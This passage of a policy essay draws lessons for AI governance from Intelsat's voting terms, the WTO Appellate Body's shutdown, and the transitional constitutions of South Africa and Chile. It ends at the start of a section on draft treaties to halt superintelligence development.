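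The voting terms of 1973 lasted 28 years, a good record, but they did not guarantee that the organization would stay important. A declining state that relied on such an institution could keep its votes while the business moved elsewhere.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought suggested in 2025 that a group of states could use Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. The United States would begin with a few allies and keep primary control, but it would need some of their votes for important decisions. Interim terms would let the project start quickly. Forethought argues only that Intelsat is a promising design if states build AGI together, not that they should.

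A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), describes a version in more detail, though its author did not plan to pursue the idea further. In Forethought's newsletter summary, the founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries would vote according to their equity in the project. Members would ban training the most advanced AI models outside the project.

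Forethought argues that the enormous potential gains from AGI could make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a great deal to an ally. Those gains would also make control more valuable to the leading country. When the United States lost its majority in Intelsat in 1973, it gave up control of a telephone network, but not of its economy, rockets or army. If most future economic and military strength came from one AGI project, accepting a minority vote in it would be a much larger sacrifice.

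Interim terms appealed to Europe in 1964 because it expected to be stronger at the next negotiation. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if AI widens its lead. Its allies would then have even more to worry about, because they would be the declining states and a promise to renegotiate would lose value as their bargaining power fell.

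Intelsat could largely separate civilian from military use. Armed forces built their own classified satellites, which the treaty exempted. A similar exemption would be much harder to accept for AGI, since the same model might design medicines, break into computer networks and plan a military campaign. Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few trusted countries, and hopes that AI might eventually help monitor shared models for military use. Without such monitoring, members would have to trust the host not to run a more powerful copy for itself.

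Speed is one of the model's attractions. Governments signed the interim agreement two years after the Satellite Act, and the first satellite was in orbit eight months later. But the permanent terms took eight and a half years from the interim signing. If a group postponed the hardest questions about AGI, its project could succeed before the second conference met. The interim terms would then matter far more than they did in Intelsat, and the allies would have good reason to fight over them at the start.

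Governments would also find it harder to make companies comply. In the 1960s the American government controlled the rockets and created Comsat by law before AT&T had built a system of its own. Today private companies own nearly all the specialized chips used for AI. A ban on training outside the project would require governments to stop or absorb work in which these companies have already invested heavily.

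Allies would have more leverage over the United States than Europe had in 1964, because the most advanced chips depend on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. The 2026 proposal makes the Netherlands a founder for that reason but leaves out Taiwan, so one of the project's most important suppliers would have no founding vote. It also leaves out China, though Forethought acknowledges that including competitors could reduce the risk of a race or a war, while making agreement slower. Intelsat could manage without the Soviet Union because Intersputnik remained small, but an AGI project couldn't count on a Chinese rival staying small.

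## The WTO Appellate Body

The American veto in the IMF protects existing rules, but the United States used a similar right in the World Trade Organization to shut down a court. The WTO's 166 members have agreed to limit their tariffs and subsidies, and from 1995 its Appellate Body gave the final ruling in disputes between them over those limits. The United States did much to create this court but later refused to approve new judges. Since December 2019, the court has had too few to hear a case.

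### One rule for rulings, another for judges

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the WTO, a panel could rule on a dispute, but its ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the loser could block it. This frustrated the United States, which brought many complaints. Other governments disliked the American habit of punishing trading partners without waiting for a ruling. In the talks that created the WTO, the United States got rulings that losers could not block, and the others got a promise that members would take their disputes to the WTO first.

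Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), a panel, usually of three people chosen for the case, still hears the complaint. Its report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, which reverses the old rule. Either side could first appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven, three of whom sat on each case. Its rulings also took effect unless every member agreed to reject them. If the loser did not change its policy, the winner could raise tariffs against it in proportion to the harm.

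Judges served four years and could serve a second term. The rules require members to fill vacancies as they arise, but members appoint judges by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. Blocking a ruling requires all 166 members to agree.

When WTO members cannot agree on new Appellate Body judges, the sitting judges' terms run out and the court shrinks. A state that can veto appointments can therefore end such an institution by waiting. Deadlock in the IMF leaves voting shares unchanged, so a state that can veto changes there can preserve the existing arrangement.

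### The American complaints

By 2020 the United States had brought about 124 complaints, more than any other member, and had faced about 155. It won most of the cases it took to a ruling and lost most of those brought against it. A critic's *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) pointed out that the United States had lost far more cases than any other country. These losses do not show bias, because governments mostly bring complaints they expect to win, and complainants from every country usually do win.

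The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) set out its grievances in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). Its procedural complaints were that the judges overran their 90-day deadline, reviewed panels' findings of fact when they were supposed to consider only law, and gave opinions on questions they did not need to settle. USTR also objected that the judges treated their earlier rulings as binding precedent.

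The most serious charge was that the judges had invented obligations, above all on trade remedies, which are extra duties on imports that a foreign government subsidizes or that a foreign firm "dumps" by selling them for less than it charges at home. American officials calculated dumping by a method called zeroing. Suppose a firm charges $100 at home and makes two sales in the United States, one at $80 and one at $120. Its average American price is the same as its home price, but the officials counted the first sale as $20 of dumping and the second as zero. They therefore found $20 of dumping on $200 of sales and could impose a 10 per cent duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, although American negotiators believed they had never agreed to give it up.

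In 2011 the judges also held that government ownership alone does not make a company a "public body" capable of granting subsidies. This made it harder to impose duties on the customers of Chinese state banks and steel mills.

Some other members shared the American concerns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, while the court's defenders pointed to its limited resources and the vague treaty text. Members could have corrected a bad ruling by agreeing on a new interpretation, but they agreed on very little. Jennifer Hillman, a former judge on the court, told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that the court's strength had helped unbalance the WTO, whose other functions were weak.

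### How the court emptied

The United States began by objecting to individual judges. The Obama administration did not support a second term for Hillman in 2011, and in 2016 it blocked one for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it disliked rulings he had taken part in. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI), traces the departures from June 2017 onwards. Two more terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one judge, whose term ended a year later.

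President Biden kept the block in place. On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start choosing judges. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that this was the 102nd time the group had asked. The United States refused again and cited 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019.

Panels still hear cases, but members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has no judges, so appeals stay pending indefinitely. The loser can therefore appeal "into the void", as trade lawyers put it, and the winner never gets permission to retaliate. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, counted 25 panel reports from 2020 to 2022, and governments appealed 18 of them into the void. The defendant made 17 of those appeals. The United States made eight,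 five of them in disputes with countries other than China, and India made three.

In January 2026 a WTO panel upheld a Chinese complaint that tax credits in Biden's Inflation Reduction Act unlawfully favoured American-made parts. The Trump administration had already cut back much of that law, but The Daily Star's *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies* (2026) reported in February that the administration was appealing the ruling. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, sees a contradiction between such conduct and demands for new limits on other countries' subsidies.

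### The substitute court

In April 2020 nineteen members, counting the European Union as one, set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They promised to send appeals against each other to three arbitrators from a pool of ten. They could agree to this in advance because a government that does not yet know whether it will be the complainant or the defendant may want a fair procedure. Once it has lost a dispute, it would rather appeal "into the void", to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case. Pahis found that governments did so in 18 of the 22 disputes where the MPIA did not rule it out. In the five disputes where the parties had agreed to arbitrate, losing defendants appealed only twice.

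The MPIA has grown steadily. It had 62 members, with 60.4 per cent of world trade, when Cambodia joined in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The 62 include the European Union and each of its 27 states, so counting the EU and its states as one gives 35 participants. The United States and India are not among them. The participants still want the full system back, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026).

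Members have rarely used the arbitration arrangement, which is described on a law firm's website (International Arbitration, 2025). The first award, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. The second, in July 2025, concerned a European complaint about China's enforcement of intellectual property. The arbitrators ruled largely against China, whose courts had stopped patent holders from suing in other countries.

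China, a rising state, has belonged to the MPIA from the start and so has accepted a shared appeal process with many governments that worry about its growth. Its commitment is limited, because it can still block a ruling in a dispute with the United States, which is not a member, by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. The European Union, Pakistan and China have each done this against a non-member.

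Governments also kept bringing cases to the WTO. They started about 24 disputes a year before the court closed and about seven a year from 2020 to 2022, but *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) reports a recovery. A complaint can still press another government to settle, even though the ruling may never take effect.

### Equal treatment and the Yaoundé conference

In December 2025 the United States challenged one of the WTO's founding principles, most-favoured-nation treatment. This principle normally requires a member that lowers a tariff for one country to lower it for all members. If the United States cuts its tariff on Japanese cars in return for access to Japan's market, German and Chinese carmakers also get the lower tariff, even though their governments conceded nothing. USTR (2025) argued that the principle suited a time when countries were expected to adopt open markets,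 and that this expectation had been naive. Without naming China, it complained that one country now manufactures more than the next nine combined.

The United States (2026) followed in March with detailed proposals. Under these, equal treatment could depend on how open a country's market is and how fairly it competes. Groups of members could limit an agreement's benefits to those who sign it. Richer countries could no longer claim the privileges of developing ones. Each government would decide whether its national security required a trade barrier, and WTO judges could only note that it had invoked national security. The paper did not include the Appellate Body among its six topics.

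The proposals partly return to older American practice, since the United States gave equal treatment only conditionally from 1778 until 1923. They also have some support abroad, because the European Union has called for a debate on the same principle. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), a senator objected that the administration had not consulted Congress, which had written equal treatment into American law.

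Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026 but did not agree on an overall declaration or on their main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Turkey, which blocked an extension of the 28-year-old ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions. The other 164 members had accepted the extension. The United States had used the consensus rule to close the Appellate Body, and Brazil and Turkey used the same rule to defeat an American proposal. The impasse also held up a reform plan that Washington favoured. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the WTO would "play only a limited role in future global trade policy efforts".

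The Appellate Body hardly featured at the conference, and Lari-Williams (2026), in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, called dispute reform a "footnote" to it. In June the European Union said that work on dispute reform should resume "when the conditions are ripe" (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, 2026). By October there was still no real progress on any part of WTO reform, according to Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026).

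### Why the United States stopped the court

Judicial overreach does not fully explain US opposition to the Appellate Body, because the United States also rejected a court with tighter limits. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that reaffirmed the deadline for rulings, barred the review of facts and stated that rulings were not binding precedent. The United States turned it down, saying that the judges had already ignored such limits and nobody had explained why. The MPIA then adopted several of the same limits, and its arbitrators departed from some of the Appellate Body's precedents, but the United States did not join. Still, overreach was more than a pretext. By its own account, the United States had been complaining about it for over twenty years by 2020, which would mean the complaints began before China joined the WTO in December 2001.

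China's rise made the Appellate Body less valuable to the United States, although a declining state might be expected to value judges who could later restrain a stronger rival. American officials came to believe that WTO rules barely constrained China's state-led economy, so the Appellate Body limited American import duties without limiting the practices those duties were meant to offset. In his introduction to USTR's report, Robert Lighthizer (2020), then the trade representative, said that several rulings had harmed the country's ability to respond to China. But many of the rulings on zeroing came from complaints by the European Union, Japan, Canada and Mexico. The EU and Japan also face Chinese competition, yet they joined an appeal system that includes China.

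Domestic politics could explain why the United States reacted differently. Its steel industry and other producers rely heavily on anti-dumping duties and have long lobbied against the rulings. A lasting coalition of industries could also explain why the policy outlasted three changes of president, which a single leader or party cannot.

An offer that separated these motives would provide better evidence. If the United States accepted a binding trade court that included only its allies, China would look like the main reason for its refusal. If it rejected even that court, resistance at home would look more important. The one partial test so far was a dispute over car parts under the North American trade agreement, which involved neither China nor the Appellate Body. A panel ruled for Mexico and Canada, and two years later the United States had still not complied. Internal records showing which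 rulings led the United States to block each appointment would also help. For now, the rulings on trade remedies seem to have created the opposition, and competition from China made it harder for any president to give way.

### Would a looser court have survived?

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that escape clauses make trade agreements last longer. An escape clause lets a government temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. Governments cannot predict when a surge of imports will create overwhelming pressure for protection, and a rigid agreement may then force them to choose between political disaster and exit.

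Suppose membership is worth 3 to a government in an ordinary year. In one year out of five, on average, pressure at home against keeping the market open makes membership worth −7. Its average value is therefore 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1 per year. A government that looks five years ahead will leave in a bad year, because staying would mean losing 7 now for an expected gain of 5 later.

If the government can protect an industry for a year in return for a penalty of 4, and protection is worth 10 to it in a bad year, that year yields −7 + 10 − 4 = −1. An average year is then worth 2.2, so staying in the agreement is worth −1 + 11 = 10. The penalty also has to discourage routine use. If protection is worth 1 in an ordinary year and the penalty is below 1, the government would gain by suspending its obligations every year, and its partners would gain little from the agreement. A penalty above 9 would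 make it leave the agreement in a bad year.

The WTO has an escape clause that lets members impose temporary "safeguard" tariffs when a surge of imports seriously harms an industry. But the Appellate Body ruled against nearly every safeguard it reviewed, including President George W. Bush's steel tariffs of 2002, which he lifted the next year under threat of European retaliation. Its rulings on zeroing also limited antidumping duties, another form of relief from imports. By Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning, the Appellate Body made the agreement more fragile by making it too hard for members to suspend their commitments temporarily.

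More deference on trade remedies would probably have removed the oldest American grievance and might have kept the Appellate Body open for longer. GATT's weaker system lasted 47 years with the United States as a member, though it never had to handle a competitor like China. The United States now demands much more than deference, including a security exception that no judge can review. Governments could use such an exception in ordinary years as well as bad ones, because using it would carry no fixed penalty. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, concluded that many ideas from the reform talks would likewise weaken appeals.

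A different appointment rule might have protected the Appellate Body more directly. Judges could have stayed until members chose their successors, or members could have filled vacancies by vote once a deadline passed. The United States would then have had to obey the rulings, openly defy them or leave the WTO. It might not have signed on those terms in 1994, because the veto it had under the existing rule could have reassured it even if it did not foresee using it.

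The present system is already looser, and Brazil is now testing it. On 24 November 2026, Brazil asked for a panel on additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on Brazilian goods. The United States objected, which a defendant may do once. If Brazil asks again, the panel will go ahead. If Brazil then wins, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges.

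## South Africa and Chile, where outgoing rulers wrote constitutions

The United States could disable the WTO's appeal court and keep trading, but a ruling party about to lose power at home has less freedom because its supporters will have to live under whatever rules its successors keep. Chile's military government gave up power in 1990 and South Africa's white government in 1994, and both tried to shape those rules before they left. South Africa's outgoing party accepted a guaranteed place in government for only five years. Chile's outgoing regime gave its allies extra seats and vetoes with no end date, and their opponents took 15 to 32 years to remove them.

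### Slovo's clauses that would expire

In 1992 President F. W. de Klerk's National Party was negotiating with Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC). The National Party had ruled South Africa since 1948 and had created apartheid. Most South Africans were black and had no vote in national elections, so the party could expect to lose the first free election by a wide margin, and probably every later one. De Klerk wanted the constitution to entrench power-sharing, while Mandela wanted simple majority rule, according to The Independent on Sunday's *Mandela agrees to postponement of majority rule*.

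Joe Slovo, who chaired the ANC's ally, the South African Communist Party, suggested a compromise. Dixon (1992), in *Winning democracy in South Africa*, quotes his two most controversial proposals. The first was a "sunset" clause that would make power-sharing compulsory for a fixed number of years, with cabinet posts in proportion to votes and procedures that kept small parties from paralysing the government. The second was that the new government would honour the contracts of existing civil servants, soldiers and police, or compensate them for retiring. Slovo told The Independent that power-sharing might last three to five years. He would accept a compromise only if it did not permanently block majority rule.

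Slovo was sure that the ANC would win an election, but it would then inherit an army, police force, civil service and judiciary that had served apartheid and could sabotage its work. The ANC also had no civil service of its own ready to take over, as We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* points out. Slovo hoped that careful concessions would split some of the government's side from the hard-line right.

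Pallo Jordan, a member of the ANC's leadership, thought the party would be "building its own funeral pyre". He argued that lenient treatment emboldened repressive armies. Slovo conceded that the old guard might use its cabinet seats to obstruct the majority, but waiting for complete victory was also risky, because the economy was deteriorating and the ANC might be no stronger in two years. By the end of 1992 the ANC had accepted power-sharing for a fixed period.

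### What the interim constitution promised

South Africa's white-dominated parliament passed an interim constitution in December 1993 by 247 votes to 45, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Interim Constitution Accord*. It took effect on 27 April 1994, during the first election open to all races.

South Africa's 1993 interim constitution entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly to a share of the cabinet. The ANC won 252 seats, the National Party 82 and the Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party, 43. The constitution set the number of seats needed for each cabinet post by dividing the three parties' 377 seats by 28, one more than the number of posts, which gives about 13.5. The ANC therefore got 18 ministers, the National Party six and Inkatha three. De Klerk also became one of two deputy presidents.

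These posts carried no veto. The cabinet had to look for consensus, but if it found none, the president decided which ministries each party would run. The other parties could choose only which of their own members would head them.

Public employees kept their jobs, and the state could not cut their pensionable salaries. A commission under a judge could reverse improper appointments and pay rises made between April 1993 and September 1994, so the outgoing government could not abuse this guarantee by promoting its friends at the last minute. The state could take property only for public purposes and had to pay compensation that the owner accepted or a court thought just. The court had to consider both the property's market value and how the owner had acquired it. People who had lost land under racial laws could claim it back.

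The newly elected parliament had to write the final constitution under more than thirty principles that it could not amend. One of them kept the shared cabinet until 30 April 1999. A new Constitutional Court had to certify that the text complied. In September 1996 the Court refused, partly because the draft protected the bill of rights too weakly against amendment and gave the provinces too little power. Parliament revised the text in October, the Court approved it in December, and the constitution took effect in February 1997.

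The final text also needed a two-thirds majority, which the ANC did not have. But if the draft failed to get two-thirds, a simple majority could eventually put a certified text to a referendum, where it needed 60 per cent of the vote. The ANC had won 63 per cent in 1994, so the National Party's power to block the constitution was weaker than the two-thirds rule suggested.

### After the National Party left

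On 9 May 1996, the day after parliament adopted the final text, de Klerk announced that the National Party would leave the government at the end of June. He complained that the new constitution did not provide for joint decisions in the executive, and that the ANC was acting "more and more as if they no longer need multi-party government", according to the Los Angeles Times' *De Klerk to Pull Party Out of S. African Government*. Political insiders told the newspaper that he also feared a split in his party. The timing suggests that the party also left because the ANC had less need of its votes once they had helped to pass the constitution.

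The National Party's withdrawal from the government caused no constitutional crisis, because the interim constitution let the other parties share out any posts that a party declined. The World Bank reported that the ANC then held 24 cabinet posts and Inkatha held three. In *Mandela Statement on NP's Withdrawal*, Mandela (1996) thanked de Klerk and promised that government policies would not change. The National Party hoped to do better in opposition, but it won only about 7 per cent of the vote in 1999 and dissolved in 2005.

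The right to cabinet seats lapsed in 1999, but the Constitutional Court, the bill of rights and proportional representation have lasted. The final constitution also kept a property clause, though its meaning is now in dispute. In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a law on taking land without compensation (Patel, *High Court showdown*, 2026). The Democratic Alliance held cabinet seats in Ramaphosa's coalition, but they had not stopped him from signing the law. It therefore turned to the courts, joining two campaign groups in challenging the law before the Western Cape High Court in August 2026 (Hawker, *Unpacked*, 2026). One of the groups, AfriForum, argued that the constitution has no category of expropriation without compensation (Nemakonde, *Expropriation Act case*, 2026).

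### Chile's harder lock-in

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a coup in 1973 and introduced a new constitution in 1980, expecting to go on governing under it as president. Ríos Álvarez (2006), in *La reforma de 2005 a la Constitución chilena*, notes that it let the president dissolve the lower house once in each term. In October 1988 Pinochet lost a plebiscite on another eight years in office. His government then negotiated amendments with the opposition, and voters approved them in July 1989. One amendment abolished the dissolution power, which would otherwise have passed to Pinochet's opponents.

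The outgoing side kept other protections, including nine appointed senators. The National Security Council, which included the military commanders, named four of them, the Supreme Court three and the president two, according to the ACE Project. The 1989 amendments diluted this group by raising the number of elected senators from 26 to 38. But the centre-left coalition that won the 1989 election took only 22 of the elected seats, short of a majority in the 47-member Senate.

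The electoral system gave every district two seats. The leading list of candidates won both only if it got more than twice as many votes as the second list. If the centre-left won a district by 66 per cent to 34, each side got one seat. A coalition with slightly over a third of the votes in every district could therefore win half of the elected seats. In the Senate, that would be 19 seats, and with the nine appointed senators the coalition would have 28 of 47.

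The losing side could thus block constitutional amendments. These needed the votes of three-fifths of each house, or two-thirds for the most sensitive chapters, such as those on rights and the armed forces.

| Protection | What it did | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed senators | Gave the right extra votes in the Senate | Abolished in September 2005; the last left in March 2006 |
| Military commanders whom the president could not dismiss | Kept the army outside civilian control | September 2005 |
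| Two-seat districts | Over-represented the second-largest coalition | Replaced in 2015; the first election under new rules was in 2017 |
| Three-fifths and two-thirds majorities for amendments | Let a minority block change | Reduced to four-sevenths in August 2022 |

President Ricardo Lagos negotiated the 2005 reform with the right and then signed it. One of its main changes, according to JURIST's *New Chile constitution* (2005), was to abolish lifetime Senate seats, one of which Pinochet had taken in 1998. Vergara stresses in *The Battle for Chile's Constitution* that the reform kept the two-seat electoral system.

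The right probably agreed to give up the appointed senators because they no longer favoured it as reliably. Centre-left presidents now filled the president's share of the appointed seats, and a former centre-left president, Eduardo Frei, sat in the Senate for life. The two-seat system still helped the right, and it lasted another ten years. Lock-in of this kind depends on who later controls the appointments, and outgoing rulers may not be able to determine that for long.

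The rules also damaged the constitution's legitimacy. In October 2019 a rise in subway fares in Santiago set off huge protests, and the main parties agreed to hold a referendum on a new constitution. *Chile* (2021), an article in a Spanish political science journal, traces both the unrest and the proposed solution to four decades of constitutional history. In October 2020, 78 per cent of voters chose to replace the constitution.

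The protesters had other grievances, including low pensions and the price of services, and most of Pinochet's protections had already gone by 2019. Voters then rejected draft constitutions in 2022 and 2023, so the much-amended 1980 constitution stayed in force. They evidently disliked its origins, but not enough to accept either replacement. The original lock-in gave the outgoing side about fifteen years of strong protection, at the risk that its opponents would one day discard the whole constitution, including parts they might have kept on their merits.

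### Courts as insurance

The political scientist Tom Ginsburg argues that politicians who may lose the next election have good reason to create a strong court. Suppose a party values governing without a court at 10 and governing under one at 8. In opposition, it gets 4 if a court protects it and nothing otherwise. If it has an even chance of winning, it expects 6 with a court and 5 without one. It prefers having no court only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds.

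Ginsburg tested this on Eastern Europe in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*. He compared features of each country's constitutional court with the strength of the largest party in its legislature, assuming that a dominant party has less to fear from elections. He reports that the design of the courts reflected uncertainty about elections. His book *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) makes a similar argument about Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia.

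South Africa fits only half of the theory. The National Party was almost certain to lose, so it had strong reason to want a court, but the ANC was almost certain to win. In the example, a court is worth 4 to a party that is sure to lose and leaves a party that is sure to win worse off by 2. The winner will agree only if the loser offers something worth at least 2 in return, which in South Africa was a peaceful handover of the state. The ANC also had its own reasons to want a bill of rights after decades of bans and detention without trial. A declining state is in much the same position as the National Party, because if both sides know which will be weaker, the weaker one has to offer the other something in return for protection.

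The winner of an election may also delay an institution it had supported. Italy's Christian Democrats supported a constitutional court while writing the 1948 constitution, when they did not know who would govern. They then won the election, and the court did not start work until 1956. The left had opposed the court but supported it once in opposition.

Competition can also make courts weaker. *Judges and Politicians* argues that in countries that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, insecure governments need favourable rulings more and so put more pressure on judges. Differences in uncertainty also can't explain why so many countries have strong courts. Issacharoff (2009) found in *Constitutional Courts* that every new democracy except Estonia had either created a constitutional court or given its supreme court ample power to strike down laws. Ginsburg's theory is more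 useful for explaining how strong a court is than whether a country has one.

### Courts as a refuge for old elites

Ran Hirschl gave a less flattering account in *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), which compares Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa. He argued that elites who are losing control of parliament move decisions to the courts because they expect judges to share their values. South Africa's government had long rejected a bill of rights, but in 1986, as white rule became harder to sustain, it asked its law commission to study one.

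Insurance is useful to any party that might lose, and different parties may need it at different times. Hirschl's elites, by contrast, do not expect to win again, so they need judges who will keep favouring them. That explains the National Party's motives well, but the party did not get a court that favoured it. The interim constitution reserved four of the eleven places for existing judges, but Mandela made the appointments with the agreement of a cabinet in which the ANC held two-thirds of the posts. The Court's first president, Arthur Chaskalson, had helped to defend Mandela at his trial in the 1960s. In 1995 the Court abolished the death penalty, which the old government had used heavily.

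### Constitutions inherited from autocrats

Many scholars doubted that such arrangements could last. Barbara Geddes, cited in Albertus and Menaldo (2014), thought transition pacts mattered little because nobody could enforce them afterwards. James Fearon argued that a minority expecting to weaken might do better to fight for autonomy than to trust a power-sharing constitution.

Outgoing rulers often leave constitutions behind. Fearon and Francois, in *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, count 77 transitions to democracy between 1946 and 2004, using Albertus and Menaldo's data on constitutions. In 37 of them, or 48 per cent, the new democracy had a constitution from the autocratic period.

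*Gaming Democracy*, a separate article by Albertus and Menaldo, examines redistribution across the world from 1972 to 2008. Democracy increased redistribution only where the old elite was politically weak during the transition, for example because it faced a threat of revolution. Redistribution was also greater where the new democracy wrote its own constitution. Albertus and Menaldo's 2014 study finds that outgoing dictators who left a constitution in force were less likely to be punished severely. Pinochet died in 2006 without a conviction, although British police had arrested him in London in 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge.

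These results show that inherited constitutions are associated with safer elites, but it is harder to show how much the constitutions contribute to that safety. An elite strong enough to write the constitution probably also has money, newspapers and friends in the army, and might have protected itself without one. The protection also has drawbacks for everyone else. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo describe many South Africans as so disappointed that they want large-scale redistribution even if it means giving up democracy.

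Myanmar's generals relied on force as well as law. Their 2008 constitution gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament and required more than three-quarters of the votes for amendments. When the National League for Democracy won the 2015 election, it could pass laws but, as Fearon and Francois explain, could not carry them out in areas the army controlled. The League won again in 2020, and the army seized power in February 2021, even though the generals could already enforce their own guarantees.

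### When the strong gain by obeying

No outside power enforces a constitution against a government that controls the army. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that democracy lasts when the main parties do better by accepting its results than by overturning them. A party that loses an election will usually accept defeat if it has a reasonable chance of winning a later one. The National Party had no such chance, so it needed other reasons to comply, such as secure property, pensions and a court.

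Barry Weingast explained in 1997 why the winners might comply too. A government can often get away with mistreating one group if the others don't resist. A constitution helps by marking limits that different groups recognize, so that they know when to resist together. Suppose a ruling party gets a payoff of 6 by obeying the constitution, 9 by breaking it successfully, and 1 if it breaks it and the main groups all withdraw their support. The party does better to obey if it thinks the chance of united resistance is above three in eight. The constitution can therefore secure compliance by making united resistance likely enough, even if the party's aims stay the same.

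The ANC had strong practical reasons to obey the constitution. White South Africans owned most businesses, held many of the skilled jobs and could move money abroad. When de Klerk left the government, the currency and foreign investment were already weak, and seizing property or ignoring the courts would have weakened both further. These reasons still applied after the National Party left the cabinet, which helps explain why the courts and property rights survived.

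### How far the comparison with states holds

Winners and losers within a country depend on each other far more than rival states usually do. If white-owned factories had closed, the ANC's voters would have lost their jobs, whereas a rising state may be glad when its rival's factories close, especially if they make weapons. South Africa also merged the old army and the ANC's fighters into one force, while states keep separate armies. South African courts could call on police to carry out their orders, but an international court has no police.

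But the shared institutions that guaranteed South Africa's settlement were not neutral. The new president commanded the army and appointed the judges, and the new treasury paid the pensions. In 1995 the National Party government of the Western Cape province challenged Mandela's use of special powers to change the rules for local elections. The Constitutional Court ruled against Mandela, and he accepted the decision at once. He could have resisted, but he wanted a court that his opponents would also obey. A declining state could rely on a similar motive only if its stronger rival expected to need the same court, whether against the declining state or against others.

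The two transitions also suggest how long different provisions might last. The ANC could accept cabinet seats for its rivals because the seats would expire, much as a fixed term had made the naval limits of 1922 easier for Japan to accept. But the seats lost much of their value three years before they were due to end, when the ANC no longer needed the National Party's votes. A state that accepts a temporary share of power should therefore consider what its partners will still need from it halfway through the term.

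A declining state has its own army, an advantage the National Party gave up. Like Myanmar's generals, it can defend its guarantees by force while it remains strong enough. Its partners may hesitate to rely on it, because it could still abandon the agreement and fight.

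## Draft treaties to halt work on superintelligence

Some researchers want states to agree by treaty to stop work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks, until scientists know how to build it safely. The United States has the leading AI companies, China is not far behind, and most countries have no leading developer. Governments cannot be sure which of them is in decline, whereas South Africa's National Party could be almost certain that it would be the weaker side after 1994. Any state might sign such a treaty and later regret being bound by it.

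### Who expects to fall behind

Finke uses an estimate that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An American government could therefore see its lead as temporary. A Chinese government could fear that American companies will use AI to speed up their research and gain a permanent lead. Countries without a leading developer could fall behind both.

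METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

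At that pace, a model seven months behind the leader would manage tasks only about a quarter as long, compared with half as long if task length doubled every seven months. China could therefore stay seven months behind, and the gap in ability would still grow as progress sped up.

AI progress seems to be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is accelerating research at one leading American company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated recent progress to be about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders, including foreign governments, cannot check the estimate properly.

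These figures are weak evidence about work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the results useful. The figures also don't measure chips, factories or armies. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but a country that is only months behind in models can be years behind in the hardware for making more of them. The hardware gap may matter more to a treaty, because chips largely determine how fast each side could restart work if the treaty failed.

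### A freeze run by two governments

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

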